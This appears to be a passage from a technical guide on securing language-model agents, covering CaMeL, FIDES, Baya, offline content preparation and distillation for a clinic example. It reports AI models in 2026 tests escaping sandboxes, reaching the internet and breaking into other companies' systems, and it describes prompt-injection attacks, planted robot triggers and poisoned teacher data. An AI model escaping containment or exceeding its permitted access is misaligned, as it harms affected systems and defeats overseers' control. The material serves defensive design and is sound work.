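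*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. Averaged over five large models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The benefit depended heavily on the model. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that adaptive attacks might do better.

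On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the output format of every tool first.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The coordinator never read the database text, but it inserted a summary of that text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so an instruction planted in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider.

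Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the 949 attack attempts per model then succeeded, but task success on the professional benchmark fell by a further 3.2 points on average. They ran all these tests without any policy on where data could go, so the results show how well CaMeL stops attackers from adding actions, but not how well it stops leaks.

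### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label combines theirs:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ means that combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read the first email and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the second, only Ben and Cara may read the summary.

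Suppose a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar:

1. FIDES fetches the emails and hides the untrusted text in variables.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into fixed fields.
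4. The planning model creates the event from those fields without reading them.

A hostile email can put a false meeting in the calendar, but it can't make the planning model delete a file. Unlike in CaMeL, the planning model may also open an email itself. If it does, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a policy check blocks consequential actions from then on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with simulated attacks. The basic planner in the table reads everything directly. The attack counts exclude cases the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

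| Planner | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped the attacks with either planner, but FIDES completed more tasks under them, averaging 50% against 42% for the basic planner. That is still far below the basic planner's 84% with no protection. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points.

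Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. This made the test easier than real use, where a team might label a dangerous field as trusted and lose the protection. They also left the yes-or-no restriction out of the version they tested, so the zero is not evidence that the restriction works.

Some of the failures were intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as needing different actions depending on what the agent reads, though a fixed program with branches could handle some of them.

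In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of protection, because unprotected agents in real products often stop to ask for approval. They count those approvals as a drawback too. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by telling the planning model which rules apply, so that it can avoid plans that break them. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

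PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email rather than ten separate actions. This saves time but relies on a single decision. If the user misses a hidden instruction in the email, approving the email makes that instruction trusted too.

### A model that never sees the data

The boundary can also keep data from the model. In Pawlak and colleagues' design, the model receives only a description of the data and writes a program, which then runs on the data where the model has no access.

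One example uses a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. A user asks which five species caused the most expensive damage. The user's software sends the model the column names, the range of each numerical column, lists of categories and a few sample values. This comes to about 4 kilobytes, compared with 1.2 megabytes for the table. The model returns a short program, which runs in an isolated part of the user's browser with no direct network access. The program shows the user that Canada geese cost the most, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes, without sending the result to the model.

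The software reuses the program on next year's file after checking that the columns it needs are still there. That check would miss a subtler change, such as a switch from dollars to thousands of dollars.

If a program needs an outside service, its request goes through a proxy that allows only listed addresses and holds the passwords itself. For simpler questions, the model can fill in a fixed form instead of writing code, with instructions such as "group by species," "add up the costs" and "keep the top five." A function that the developers wrote carries out the form, so there is no model-written code to sandbox.

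The description still reveals some of the data. In a payroll table, the top of the salary range is somebody's salary. If outsiders can add entries to the table, one of the listed categories could also contain an instruction to the model. Documents reveal more than tables because the model needs to see their layout. For a project on bank statements, Pawlak and colleagues gave the model one complete sample per layout and no later statements. Their customer chose samples that weren't sensitive.

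Returning error messages to the model is another compromise, since they help it write better corrections. The software returns syntax errors automatically, but the model receives the program's logs and output samples only if the application sends them.

Hiding the data also rules out tasks that depend on reading it, such as summarising a complaint or judging its tone. For those, the clinic would need a local model or one of the designs with a quarantined model. A local model may also be enough for writing the programs. One small enough for a laptop passed all three of Pawlak and colleagues' test tasks, though they call the result indicative because the model attempted each task only three times.

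### A poisoned document in the offline phase

A bad source can do damage even if all of these barriers hold. Suppose the clinic prepares an answer to "When should I stop eating before my operation?" The large model works in a sandbox with a folder of forty documents and no network or tools. Somebody has changed six hours to two in one of the documents, a supplier's leaflet.

The leaflet contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for prompt injections finds nothing. The model writes a clear, polite answer with the wrong number, and the answer fits the schema and the size limit. A member of staff has thirty answers to review, sees nothing odd about this one and approves it. The live system then gives the answer as approved. If twenty callers a day ask the question, 600 people will hear the wrong number within a month.

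The sandbox worked, because only a draft left it. The mistake came at approval, which made text from an untrusted source trusted in the live system. Under FIDES's rule for combining labels, the draft would have stayed untrusted because one of its sources was untrusted. A person can still decide to trust it, but should do so only after checking the number against a source the attacker could not have changed, such as the surgeons' own instructions.

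The clinic can make that check easier by storing a list of sources with each answer. Staff can also use the list to find which answers to withdraw if a leaflet turns out to be false. Better still, ordinary software can copy times and doses from a table the clinic controls, so the model writes only the words around them.

Artifacts that nobody can read are harder to check. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks in which further training planted a hidden trigger in a robot's planning model. The robot carries out harmful actions only when it receives a particular ordinary-looking command or encounters a particular cue in its surroundings. A reviewer can check a sentence against a source, but can't find such a trigger by reading a network's weights.

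### When isolation failed in 2026

Poisoning gets past isolation that works. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which the isolation itself failed.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in its internal cybersecurity tests in July got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their abilities.

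Earlier, during training in May and June, agents had reached the internet and exchanged messages, though OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the environments. They did so through an internal service that the sandboxes were allowed to use for installing software. A team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and within days agents found new ways out.

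In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it is now building more isolated sandboxes, further restricting internet access, tightening control over model weights and using more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. It also plans regular automated security testing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The cause was a wrong setting in an outside company's test environment, which left internet access open. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions online, but this was not a failure of isolation because the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

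The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, which cites the company's own account. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to change its containment and monitoring, set new rules for outside testers, and temporarily move 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not warned it of behaviour this serious. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

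A clinic's engineers have to test the isolation because any clinic can get a network setting wrong, even though few will run models that try as hard to get out as OpenAI's did. Before giving the large model real patient records, they can run a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside address, open a decoy patient file and leave a message for another session. Every attempt should fail and set off an alert that somebody reads, and the engineers should repeat the test after each update.

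## Preparing approved content and programs in advance

Even when the sandbox works, the clinic has only unapproved drafts. Text and programs need different checks, because staff can judge a sentence by reading it but usually have to run a program to find out what it does. The live system also needs a reliable way to pick the right text or program.

### A thousand lines for a hundred children

Leo, the robot that discussed books with children, needed more than 1,000 personalised lines because each of the 100 children was reading a different book. Malnatsky and colleagues split the conversation into blocks. Designers wrote the greetings, small talk and reading tips themselves, and left gaps for the language model's lines only in the blocks about the book.

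A second model then scored each line for appropriateness, clarity, accuracy, relevance, likely engagement and how much it encouraged the child to reflect. For a child who liked pirates, the first model had written a pun about grammar checkers and "Arrrr-chaic English". The second model marked it as too complex for the age group, and a human moderator had the first model write another. Moderators could also edit lines themselves.

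The scores made the review practical. The project had over 2,000 lines to check. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 17 hours, plus the time needed to get to know 100 books. Moderators saved most of that time by giving high-scoring lines only a glance.

The evaluator effectively approved those lines, but it was poorly placed to judge their accuracy. The project had only limited information about each book, so a model that misremembered a plot could write a question about something that never happens, and a similar model could score the question as accurate. If 40 of the 2,000 lines were unsuitable and the evaluator gave 30 of them low scores, the other ten would be among the lines that people barely read.

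A team can estimate how many bad lines get through by having a moderator carefully read a random sample of the high-scoring ones. But even if all 150 lines in a sample are fine, the true rate of bad lines could still be as high as 2%, or 40 in 2,000. That may be acceptable for pirate jokes, but the clinic should read every answer in full when it gives advice on when to stop eating before an operation.

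The best reviewer may be someone who knows the user. *SET-PAiREd* (2025) describes a reading robot that uses a language model to generate questions and remarks for each page, which parents can revise before the session. *Our Coding Adventure* (2025), which uses a model to personalise stories for a preschool programming robot, finds no justification so far for exposing children directly to a model's output. *ELLA* (2026), which presents a model-driven robot for the home, takes a less restrictive view. *Our Coding Adventure* also objects to models that refuse difficult subjects, arguing that neither a model nor its maker should decide what is appropriate in a classroom. Offline review leaves that decision to teachers, who can approve a story about a historical controversy that a general filter might block.

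There is little evidence yet on what Leo's prepared lines achieved. In their 2025 position paper, Malnatsky and colleagues report preliminary observations that children found the conversations interesting and thought-provoking, and felt that Leo knew them. They give no figures and leave the full results to a later paper. The project does show that a small team can prepare personal material for 100 children. *Shaping Relatable Robots*, an earlier study with 102 children, found that robot humour amused them more when it was written for their age group. That supports tailoring, though only by age group.

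### Choosing what to say

Leo's software rarely had to choose, because the script fixed the order. In a sample conversation, a boy called Jip says he loved the part where Peter Pan flies, and Leo answers, "I know, right?" The reply sounds attentive, but the designers had prepared it before Jip spoke. If he had called the flying boring, the same reply would have revealed that Leo wasn't responding to what he said. Writers can avoid this by using neutral replies or asking questions with few possible answers.

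*Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes a robot that leads music exercises in a German daycare centre. Its designers considered a language model but chose a fixed procedure for their first sessions, with "yes" and "no" buttons on the robot's tablet after each question. The designers can write a suitable next step for each answer, and the robot can't mishear the child, but the child can't tell it anything else.

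Callers to the clinic speak freely, so the clinic needs software that matches their words to one of the thirty approved answers. Each stored answer can have several examples of how people ask for it. A small model converts the caller's question *q* and each example *e* into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software compares them. It gives the answer attached to the closest example, provided that

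sim(*q*, *e*) ≥ *τ*

Here sim is a similarity score and *τ* is a threshold that the clinic sets. The system passes the call to a person if the score is below *τ*.

Raising the threshold reduces both coverage and wrong answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 calls, the system answers 900 under a loose threshold and gets 45 wrong, but answers 700 under a strict one and gets 7 wrong. Coverage falls from 90% to 70%, and the error rate among the answers given falls from 5% to 1%. The clinic can use the loose setting for questions about opening hours and the strict one for questions about fasting before an operation.

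A threshold won't catch every mix-up. "Can I eat before my operation?" and "Can I eat after my operation?" differ by one word and may get nearly the same score, even though they need different answers. If the top two matches are close, the system can ask the caller to confirm: "You want to know about eating before an operation. Is that right?" This adds a turn to the conversation but protects against an error that reviewing the answers would not reveal.

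Some answers also contain details that nobody can approve in advance, such as the time of an appointment. Staff approve a sentence with a gap, and ordinary software fills the gap from the booking system. Leo's designers filled their gaps before the session, so moderators could see the finished sentences. The clinic's staff can't fill theirs in advance, so they have to check the rules for what may go in each gap as well as the wording around it.

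### Comparisons with live dialogue

Users may not prefer live dialogue to a script, at least in short conversations. In *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare*, Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026) had 18 younger and 18 older adults talk to a robot for five minutes under each of three conditions. The robot followed a script, used a language model, or used a language model given personal information about the participant. Acceptance ratings differed little between conditions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, several older participants remarked informally that the robot seemed more intelligent or natural with the language model.

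*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a language model with a script on a task in which a robot gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Overall usability ratings did not differ significantly. Participants rated the language model higher for confidence, 5.6 against 4.4 (*p* = 0.039), but this difference could be chance because the study compared several ratings. Some participants criticised the language model for long delays and inappropriate answers, and the script for repeating itself. People in both groups wanted more varied help, such as a further hint when pointing wasn't enough, and this complaint was more common with the script.

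Both studies were short, which favours the script. Repetition that is tolerable for five minutes would probably become tiresome over four weekly sessions, and a brief chat gives a user few chances to ask for something the writers didn't foresee. Small studies can also miss real differences, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the two designs are equally good.

Some experiments remove the main advantage of live generation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) used a model to write new replies along the recommended path of a scripted negotiation exercise, so the scripted and generated versions followed the same sequence of turns. This is a fair way to compare wording, but it can't measure how well either version handles a user who leaves the path.

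The ratings also don't measure control, which is the main benefit of a script. A participant who hears one suitable reply can't tell whether the system could have given an unsuitable one. A fairer test would have users change the subject, ask for forbidden advice and return several times. It would record how often the script failed to help and how often the live model said something it shouldn't.

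### From planning problems to programs

When a request needs action rather than an answer, the large model can prepare a program. LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example of dividing this work between a model and a conventional planner. For a delivery robot, the model would list the rooms, the parcels, where each parcel should go and what the robot can do, and the planner would search for a sequence of actions that delivers every parcel.

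The planner guarantees only that the plan solves the problem as the model translated it. If the model leaves out a locked door, the planner may send the robot through that door. LLM+P also has to call the model before every plan, because each problem needs a new translation.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows that companies repeat thousands of times, where a model can write one program and then take no further part. Five of the paper's nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, so they have a commercial interest in the method. The paper reports that in the LLM+P work, language models alone failed to produce even feasible plans but succeeded when combined with a planner.

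In their system, a person first describes the workflow in a structured file. The software picks a tested template that already handles routine matters such as database connections and retries. The model writes only the part specific to this workflow, usually 20 to 50 lines of code. The program then has to pass four stages of validation:

1. **Security.** Scanners look for known dangerous patterns, such as a password stored in the code or user text inserted directly into a database command.
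2. **Syntax.** Standard tools check that the code is well formed and doesn't, for example, treat a date as a number.
3. **Execution.** The program runs in a sandbox on test inputs, including some that should produce errors.
4. **Accuracy.** The software compares the program's output with answers already known to be correct.

If a program fails a stage, the model receives the errors and writes another version.

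Trooskens and colleagues tested the system on 400 function-calling cases, which require choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs from a plain-language request. It completed 384, or 96%. The 16 failures all passed the syntax and execution stages, and only the comparison with known answers caught them. Without that comparison, the programs would have run and returned wrong values. A team therefore needs a good set of solved examples before preparing a program, and for many office tasks nobody has written one.

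The 96% is weaker evidence than it appears. Trooskens and colleagues count 16 failures among 400 compilations, which suggests that the model wrote a separate program for each case. If so, the test measured whether the model could write a program for a known case, not whether one program could handle a thousand different requests. A clinic should test the finished program on past bookings that the model hasn't seen.

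The security stage also has limits. In a separate test with 20 vulnerable programs and 20 harmless ones, it missed five of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, so the live program still needs its own sandbox. Reading the code helps, but the generated programs were harder to follow than human code. Their average cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) was 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people.

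### An insurance decision in code

Trooskens and colleagues give an example in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and returns four values: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, their A1C (a measure of blood sugar), their body mass index, and whether a cheaper treatment has failed. Fixed code then makes the decision. It approves patients who have type 2 diabetes, or who have a body mass index of at least 30 and have already tried the cheaper treatment without success. It denies everyone else.

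An auditor can read this rule and trace any decision to a line of code. Even if a chart contains a moving story or a hidden instruction to approve, the model can't grant an exception. But it can misread the chart. If it overlooks a diabetes diagnosis, the code may deny the drug even though it applies the rule correctly. The program can't detect the mistake from a yes-or-no value, since both answers look normal.

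Checks on numbers catch more. The example program sends a case to a person if A1C is outside the range 3 to 20, but its decision doesn't use A1C. The decision does use body mass index, which the written specification says to check is between 10 and 100. The published program lacks that check, unless the step that reads the chart performs it out of view. A reviewer would find the gap in a minute by comparing the program with the specification line by line, but probably not by running only a few ordinary cases.

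### Invoices still need a model

Function calling suits fixed programs because the inputs are clear. Trooskens and colleagues also tested each system on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of layouts. They measured how accurately it extracted key fields, such as the date and total, and the individual items billed.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
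| Fixed text patterns, no live model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Prepared program that calls a model to read fields | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s (median) |
| Live model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |

Without a live model, the program got only about one customer name in ten right, because suppliers print the name in different places and no fixed pattern covers them all. The prepared program therefore called a model for each extraction step, with a fixed prompt and output format. On key fields, this was exactly as accurate as using the model alone, with one field in five still wrong, but it did better on line items.

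The median time was 2.7 seconds, but about 10% of invoices needed retries, which raised the mean to 10.3 seconds and the longest time to 183 seconds. Such delays hardly matter for invoices processed overnight, but a caller on the phone would not have waited that long.

Systems differ in how much they leave to the live model. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), by Qiu and colleagues, also puts the overall workflow into code. According to Trooskens and colleagues, it still involves a model in the decision at every step, whereas the invoice program calls one only to read text.

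### When a program pays for itself

Preparing a program uses computing power before it has helped anyone. Developers measure a language model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. The number of uses at which the program breaks even is

*n*\* = *G* / (*R*ₗᵢᵥₑ − *R*ₚᵣₑₚ)

where *G* is the number of tokens spent on writing the program, *R*ₗᵢᵥₑ is the number a live model would use per request, and *R*ₚᵣₑₚ is the number the prepared program still uses per request. In the function-calling test, writing the program took 9,600 tokens, the live model used 552 per request and the program used none:

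*n*\* = 9,600 / (552 − 0) ≈ 17.4

The program starts to save tokens on its eighteenth use. After 1,000 uses, the live model would have used 552,000 tokens, more than 57 times as many as the program. If the program still needed 400 tokens per request to interpret some text, it would save only 152 tokens per request and take about 63 uses to break even.

The formula leaves out people's time, which is usually the larger expense. Suppose the tokens for the clinic's booking program cost 20 cents, an engineer spends two hours checking it at $60 an hour, and each live call would have cost two cents. The program then breaks even after $120.20 / $0.02, or about 6,000 bookings, which takes four months at 50 bookings a day. If the scheduling software changes every three months and the engineer has to repeat the check each time, the program never pays for itself. The clinic might still want it for its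 speed and predictability. In the function-calling test, the prepared programs typically ran in 4.5 milliseconds, against about two seconds for the live model. They always gave the same output for the same input, while the live model did so 95% of the time, even with its randomness set to zero.

### How Baya writes a program for one request

Trooskens and colleagues' system needs a written specification for each workflow. Baya, the web agent built by Chow and colleagues, writes a new program from a single plain-language request, so it can attempt tasks nobody has prepared for.

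For each website, engineers build a trusted set of functions by hand in advance and document what each one needs, what it changes and how it can fail. This is slow because websites' documentation of their own functions is poor. For example, the test shop's documentation lists size and colour as optional, but the shop rejects clothing without them. The engineers also had to automate a browser for missing functions, such as voting on a forum post.

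When a request arrives, a coding model in a sandbox writes a Python program that uses these functions. It can read the request and the documentation but has no access to the live site, the internet or any password. The model also writes tests with made-up responses to check that the program reports a failed request or an empty result instead of inventing an answer.

A separate process then runs the program on the live site with the user's login. No model chooses the actions at this stage, and only 11 of 627 programs called a quarantined model to interpret text.

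If the program fails, the coding model can revise it up to three times. It receives its earlier program and a restricted error message, such as a notice that the product search doesn't accept a filter called "category". It doesn't receive reviews, posts or anything else the site's users have written. If a search finds nothing, the model receives only a count of zero.

The repair step is safe only if the error messages never repeat content from the site. If an error message quoted a shop's product description, a hidden instruction in that description could reach the coding model, which would then write it into the next program. Chow and colleagues require the trusted functions to prevent this, and their guarantee doesn't cover a function that fails to do so.

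### What Baya gained and lost

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two live agents, one that could use only a browser and one that also had Baya's functions and documentation. The task completion figures are averages over three models and 581 WebArena tasks. The attack figures come from WASP, a prompt injection benchmark, with 84 attacks per model.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Time per task | Model cost per task |
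|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s | $0.70 |
| Live, browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s | $0.34 |
| Live, browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s | $0.16 |

Surprisingly, the more restricted agent completed more tasks. Writing the whole program first seems to help in some cases. When a user asked for one customer's orders and spending over four months, the live agent with functions did not filter by customer and returned another customer's figures. Baya's program included the filter, and its tests checked for it.

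However, much of Baya's lead comes from one site, the forum, where it beat both live agents by at least 39 percentage points with every model. Without the forum's 106 tasks, Baya completes about 76% of the rest and the live agent with functions about 72%. That agent then completes more tasks than Baya with two of the three models, though in one case only two more. It did especially well on the shop's administration pages. A live agent can also click a single "Reorder" button where Baya's program has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item, supply the addresses and submit it.

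The choice of tasks may also have helped Baya. Chow and colleagues removed 42 tasks that were ambiguous or impossible to complete reliably, and 31 that spanned several sites. Removing these tasks is reasonable in a benchmark, but real users make vague requests.

The attack figures in the table include every attack that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal at any point. Far fewer attacks achieved the goal. None did against the browser-only agent, and against the agent with functions, attacks succeeded with only one model on one site, at a rate of 5.6%. Baya's zero is still more reassuring than a zero from a live agent because, by design, the model that writes the program never sees the attacker's text.

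A complete program may not be the only way to get this protection. Untrusted Content Masking, another secure design, keeps the live loop but hides text written by strangers from the main model. Chow and colleagues could test it only on GitLab, the code-hosting site, where it also resisted every attack. It averaged 469 seconds and completed 75.3% of tasks there, compared with 92.9% for Baya with the same main model.

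### Reusing a program

Baya is slow because most of its work is work that users normally never see. It searches the documentation, writes and corrects the program and tests, and only then visits the site. If it uses the program only once, the user waits for all of that. The 327 seconds don't include the time engineers spent building the functions.

A simpler kind of plan can be faster. An earlier version of Baya wrote a structured list of steps instead of a full program and averaged 82 seconds per task. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, its average success rate across the four sites was 66.9%, compared with 82.4% for the full programs. Many shop tasks need calculations and repeated searches that the list format handled badly.

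Reuse would keep the full programs and spread the preparation over many requests. If preparation takes *P* seconds and running the program takes *E* seconds, the average time over *n* uses is

*P* / *n* + *E*

Chow and colleagues don't report *P* and *E* separately. If *P* is 300 seconds and *E* is 27, the average time per use matches the 87-second live agent's after five uses and is shorter than the 60-second agent's after ten. But the first user waits 327 seconds and the rest wait 27. To spare the first user that wait, the clinic would have to prepare programs for common requests before anyone calls. Chow and colleagues argue that reuse would narrow or reverse the gap with live agents, but they haven't measured this.

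Baya's programs also need changes before anyone can reuse them. One published example updates a forum member's biography, but the member's name and the new text are written into the code. A reusable version would take both as inputs and check them each time. The system would also have to recognise that "change my bio" and "update my profile text" need the same program, while "change my email address" does not. Choosing an approved answer involves the same matching problem, but a wrong match here changes data instead of only returning the wrong answer.

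Reuse would also make human review practical. An engineer can spend an hour inspecting a program that will run 10,000 times, but nobody can inspect a new program for every request while the user waits.

### What an attacker can still change

As with other fixed plans, an attacker can't add an action to Baya's program but can still corrupt the values it uses. Those values may decide which prepared branch the program takes or how often it repeats a step. Chow and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation from their guarantee. In their example, a dishonest seller uses hidden text to make an agent buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user wanted.

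An attacker doesn't always need to fool a model. Suppose a forum moderator asks for a program that deletes every post reported as spam at least three times. Somebody with three accounts can report each of a rival's posts three times, and the program will delete them, as it was written to do. CaMeL and FIDES can restrict where data goes, but they can't detect malicious reports.

Designers can limit the damage with conditions that the attacker's data can't alter. If the user asks for headphones under $200, the program can enforce that limit regardless of what is on a product page, because the limit came from the user. The user can also name approved sellers. The moderator's program can cap deletions at ten and show the list before it removes anything.

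The clinic has the same problem with its own callers. Its booking program can cancel an appointment for anyone who gives the patient's name and date of birth. An angry former partner may know both and could cancel the patient's operation without triggering an error. Engineers can require a code sent to the patient's registered phone before the cancellation step. Because the order of steps is fixed, no caller can make the program skip the code.

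## Training a small live model from a large offline one

A written program can handle cancellations, but symptoms are harder. One caller says "chest pain" and another says it feels as if somebody is sitting on him, and no list of phrases will cover everyone. The clinic needs a model that can interpret such descriptions within about a second. Its large model is too slow, but it can train a small one that is fast enough. This is called distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student.

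The clinic would go through four steps:

1. Staff collect inputs like those the live system will receive, such as 50,000 past descriptions of symptoms with the names removed.
2. The teacher reads each description offline and gives a probability to each of eight symptom categories.
3. Engineers train the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's.
4. Nurses label a fresh set of calls, engineers test the student on them, and the clinic deploys only the student.

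### The loss

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form. Its main idea was to train the student on all the teacher's probabilities instead of only the top answer. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and an even smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. These small probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other.

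They are often too small to affect training, so engineers soften them. The teacher produces a raw score *z* for each category, and the softened probability of category *i* is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is called the temperature. Suppose the teacher scores three categories for a caller whose chest feels tight after running:

| Category | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
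|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Breathing | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| Muscle | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

The order stays the same, but at the higher temperature the student learns more from the less likely categories.

Training then tries to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

*L* = *α* *T*² KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) + (1 − *α*) CE(*y*, *q*)

- *P* and *Q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both softened at the same temperature.
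- KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ) over the categories. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.
- CE(*y*, *q*), the cross-entropy, is −log of the probability that the student gives to the correct label *y* at the ordinary temperature of 1. It is large when the student thinks the correct answer unlikely.
- *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts against the correct labels.
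- *T*² makes up for a side effect of softening, which shrinks the teacher's influence on training by roughly that factor.

Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, used *α* = 0.7 and *T* = 2, so their student learned mainly from the teacher. If the examples are unlabelled, *α* is 1 and the student learns only from the teacher. A student that writes text can learn the same way, one word or piece of a word at a time.

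In one of Hinton and colleagues' tests, a large network misread 67 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test set. A smaller network misread 146 when trained in the usual way and 74 when trained to match the large one.

### Errors that carry over

Suppose that, out of 10,000 calls, the clinic's teacher is wrong on 200 (2%) and the student disagrees with the teacher on 300 (3%).

The worst outcome is that the student copies all 200 errors and its 300 disagreements fall on calls that the teacher got right. It then makes 500 errors, or 5%. In the best outcome, 200 of the disagreements fall exactly on the teacher's errors and the student gets all of those right. The other 100 disagreements are new errors, so its error rate is 1%. In general, for a teacher's error rate *e* and a disagreement rate *d*,

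|*e* − *d*| ≤ student's error rate ≤ *e* + *d*

The student will probably be nearer the top of this range, because training rewards it for copying everything the teacher does, including its errors. An engineer who tests the student only against the teacher will measure the 3% but miss the 2%, so the nurses have to label the test calls.

More training data doesn't solve this. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves for one family of statistical models that a student trained to match a biased teacher can keep a fixed amount of error no matter how many examples it gets. The paper proposes using the teacher to estimate the student's errors on examples with known answers, and shows that this removes the problem in the same setting. The clinic would also need nurses' labels to use this method.

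*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found that a bias an attacker planted in a teacher model's training data could pass to the student and even grow stronger there.

### Why rare cases can be worse

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 10,000 calls are emergencies. Even in the best case above, where the student makes only 100 errors and is 99% accurate, it could miss every emergency.

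Rare cases are at particular risk because the student sees few examples of them. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples they used for distillation. The student still recognised most 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits included information about how closely they resembled a 3. But it got 133 of the 1,010 threes wrong, about 13%, compared with under 1% of the other digits. Raising the student's bias toward answering "3" cut the 133 errors to 14. They could make this correction because they knew which digit was missing and had a test set with many examples of it, whereas a clinic may not know which emergency is missing from its old calls.

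The teacher's confidence also matters. If it gives two categories nearly equal probabilities, the student learns that the case is doubtful, but if it is confidently wrong, the student learns the mistake as a fact. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in image recognition. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, distillation raised one student's average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over training on the correct labels alone, but lowered its accuracy on the ten hardest classes by 2.6 points. On a smaller set of images with ten classes, distillation improved accuracy on even the hardest class, even though some classes had deliberately been made rare.

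Dey and Kumar report a similar case, although they compare the student with its teacher. On data from a bank's marketing calls, where 11.7% of customers signed up, the student's overall accuracy was 89.7%, only slightly below the teacher's 90.7%. But the student identified 37% of the customers who signed up, while the teacher identified 51%.

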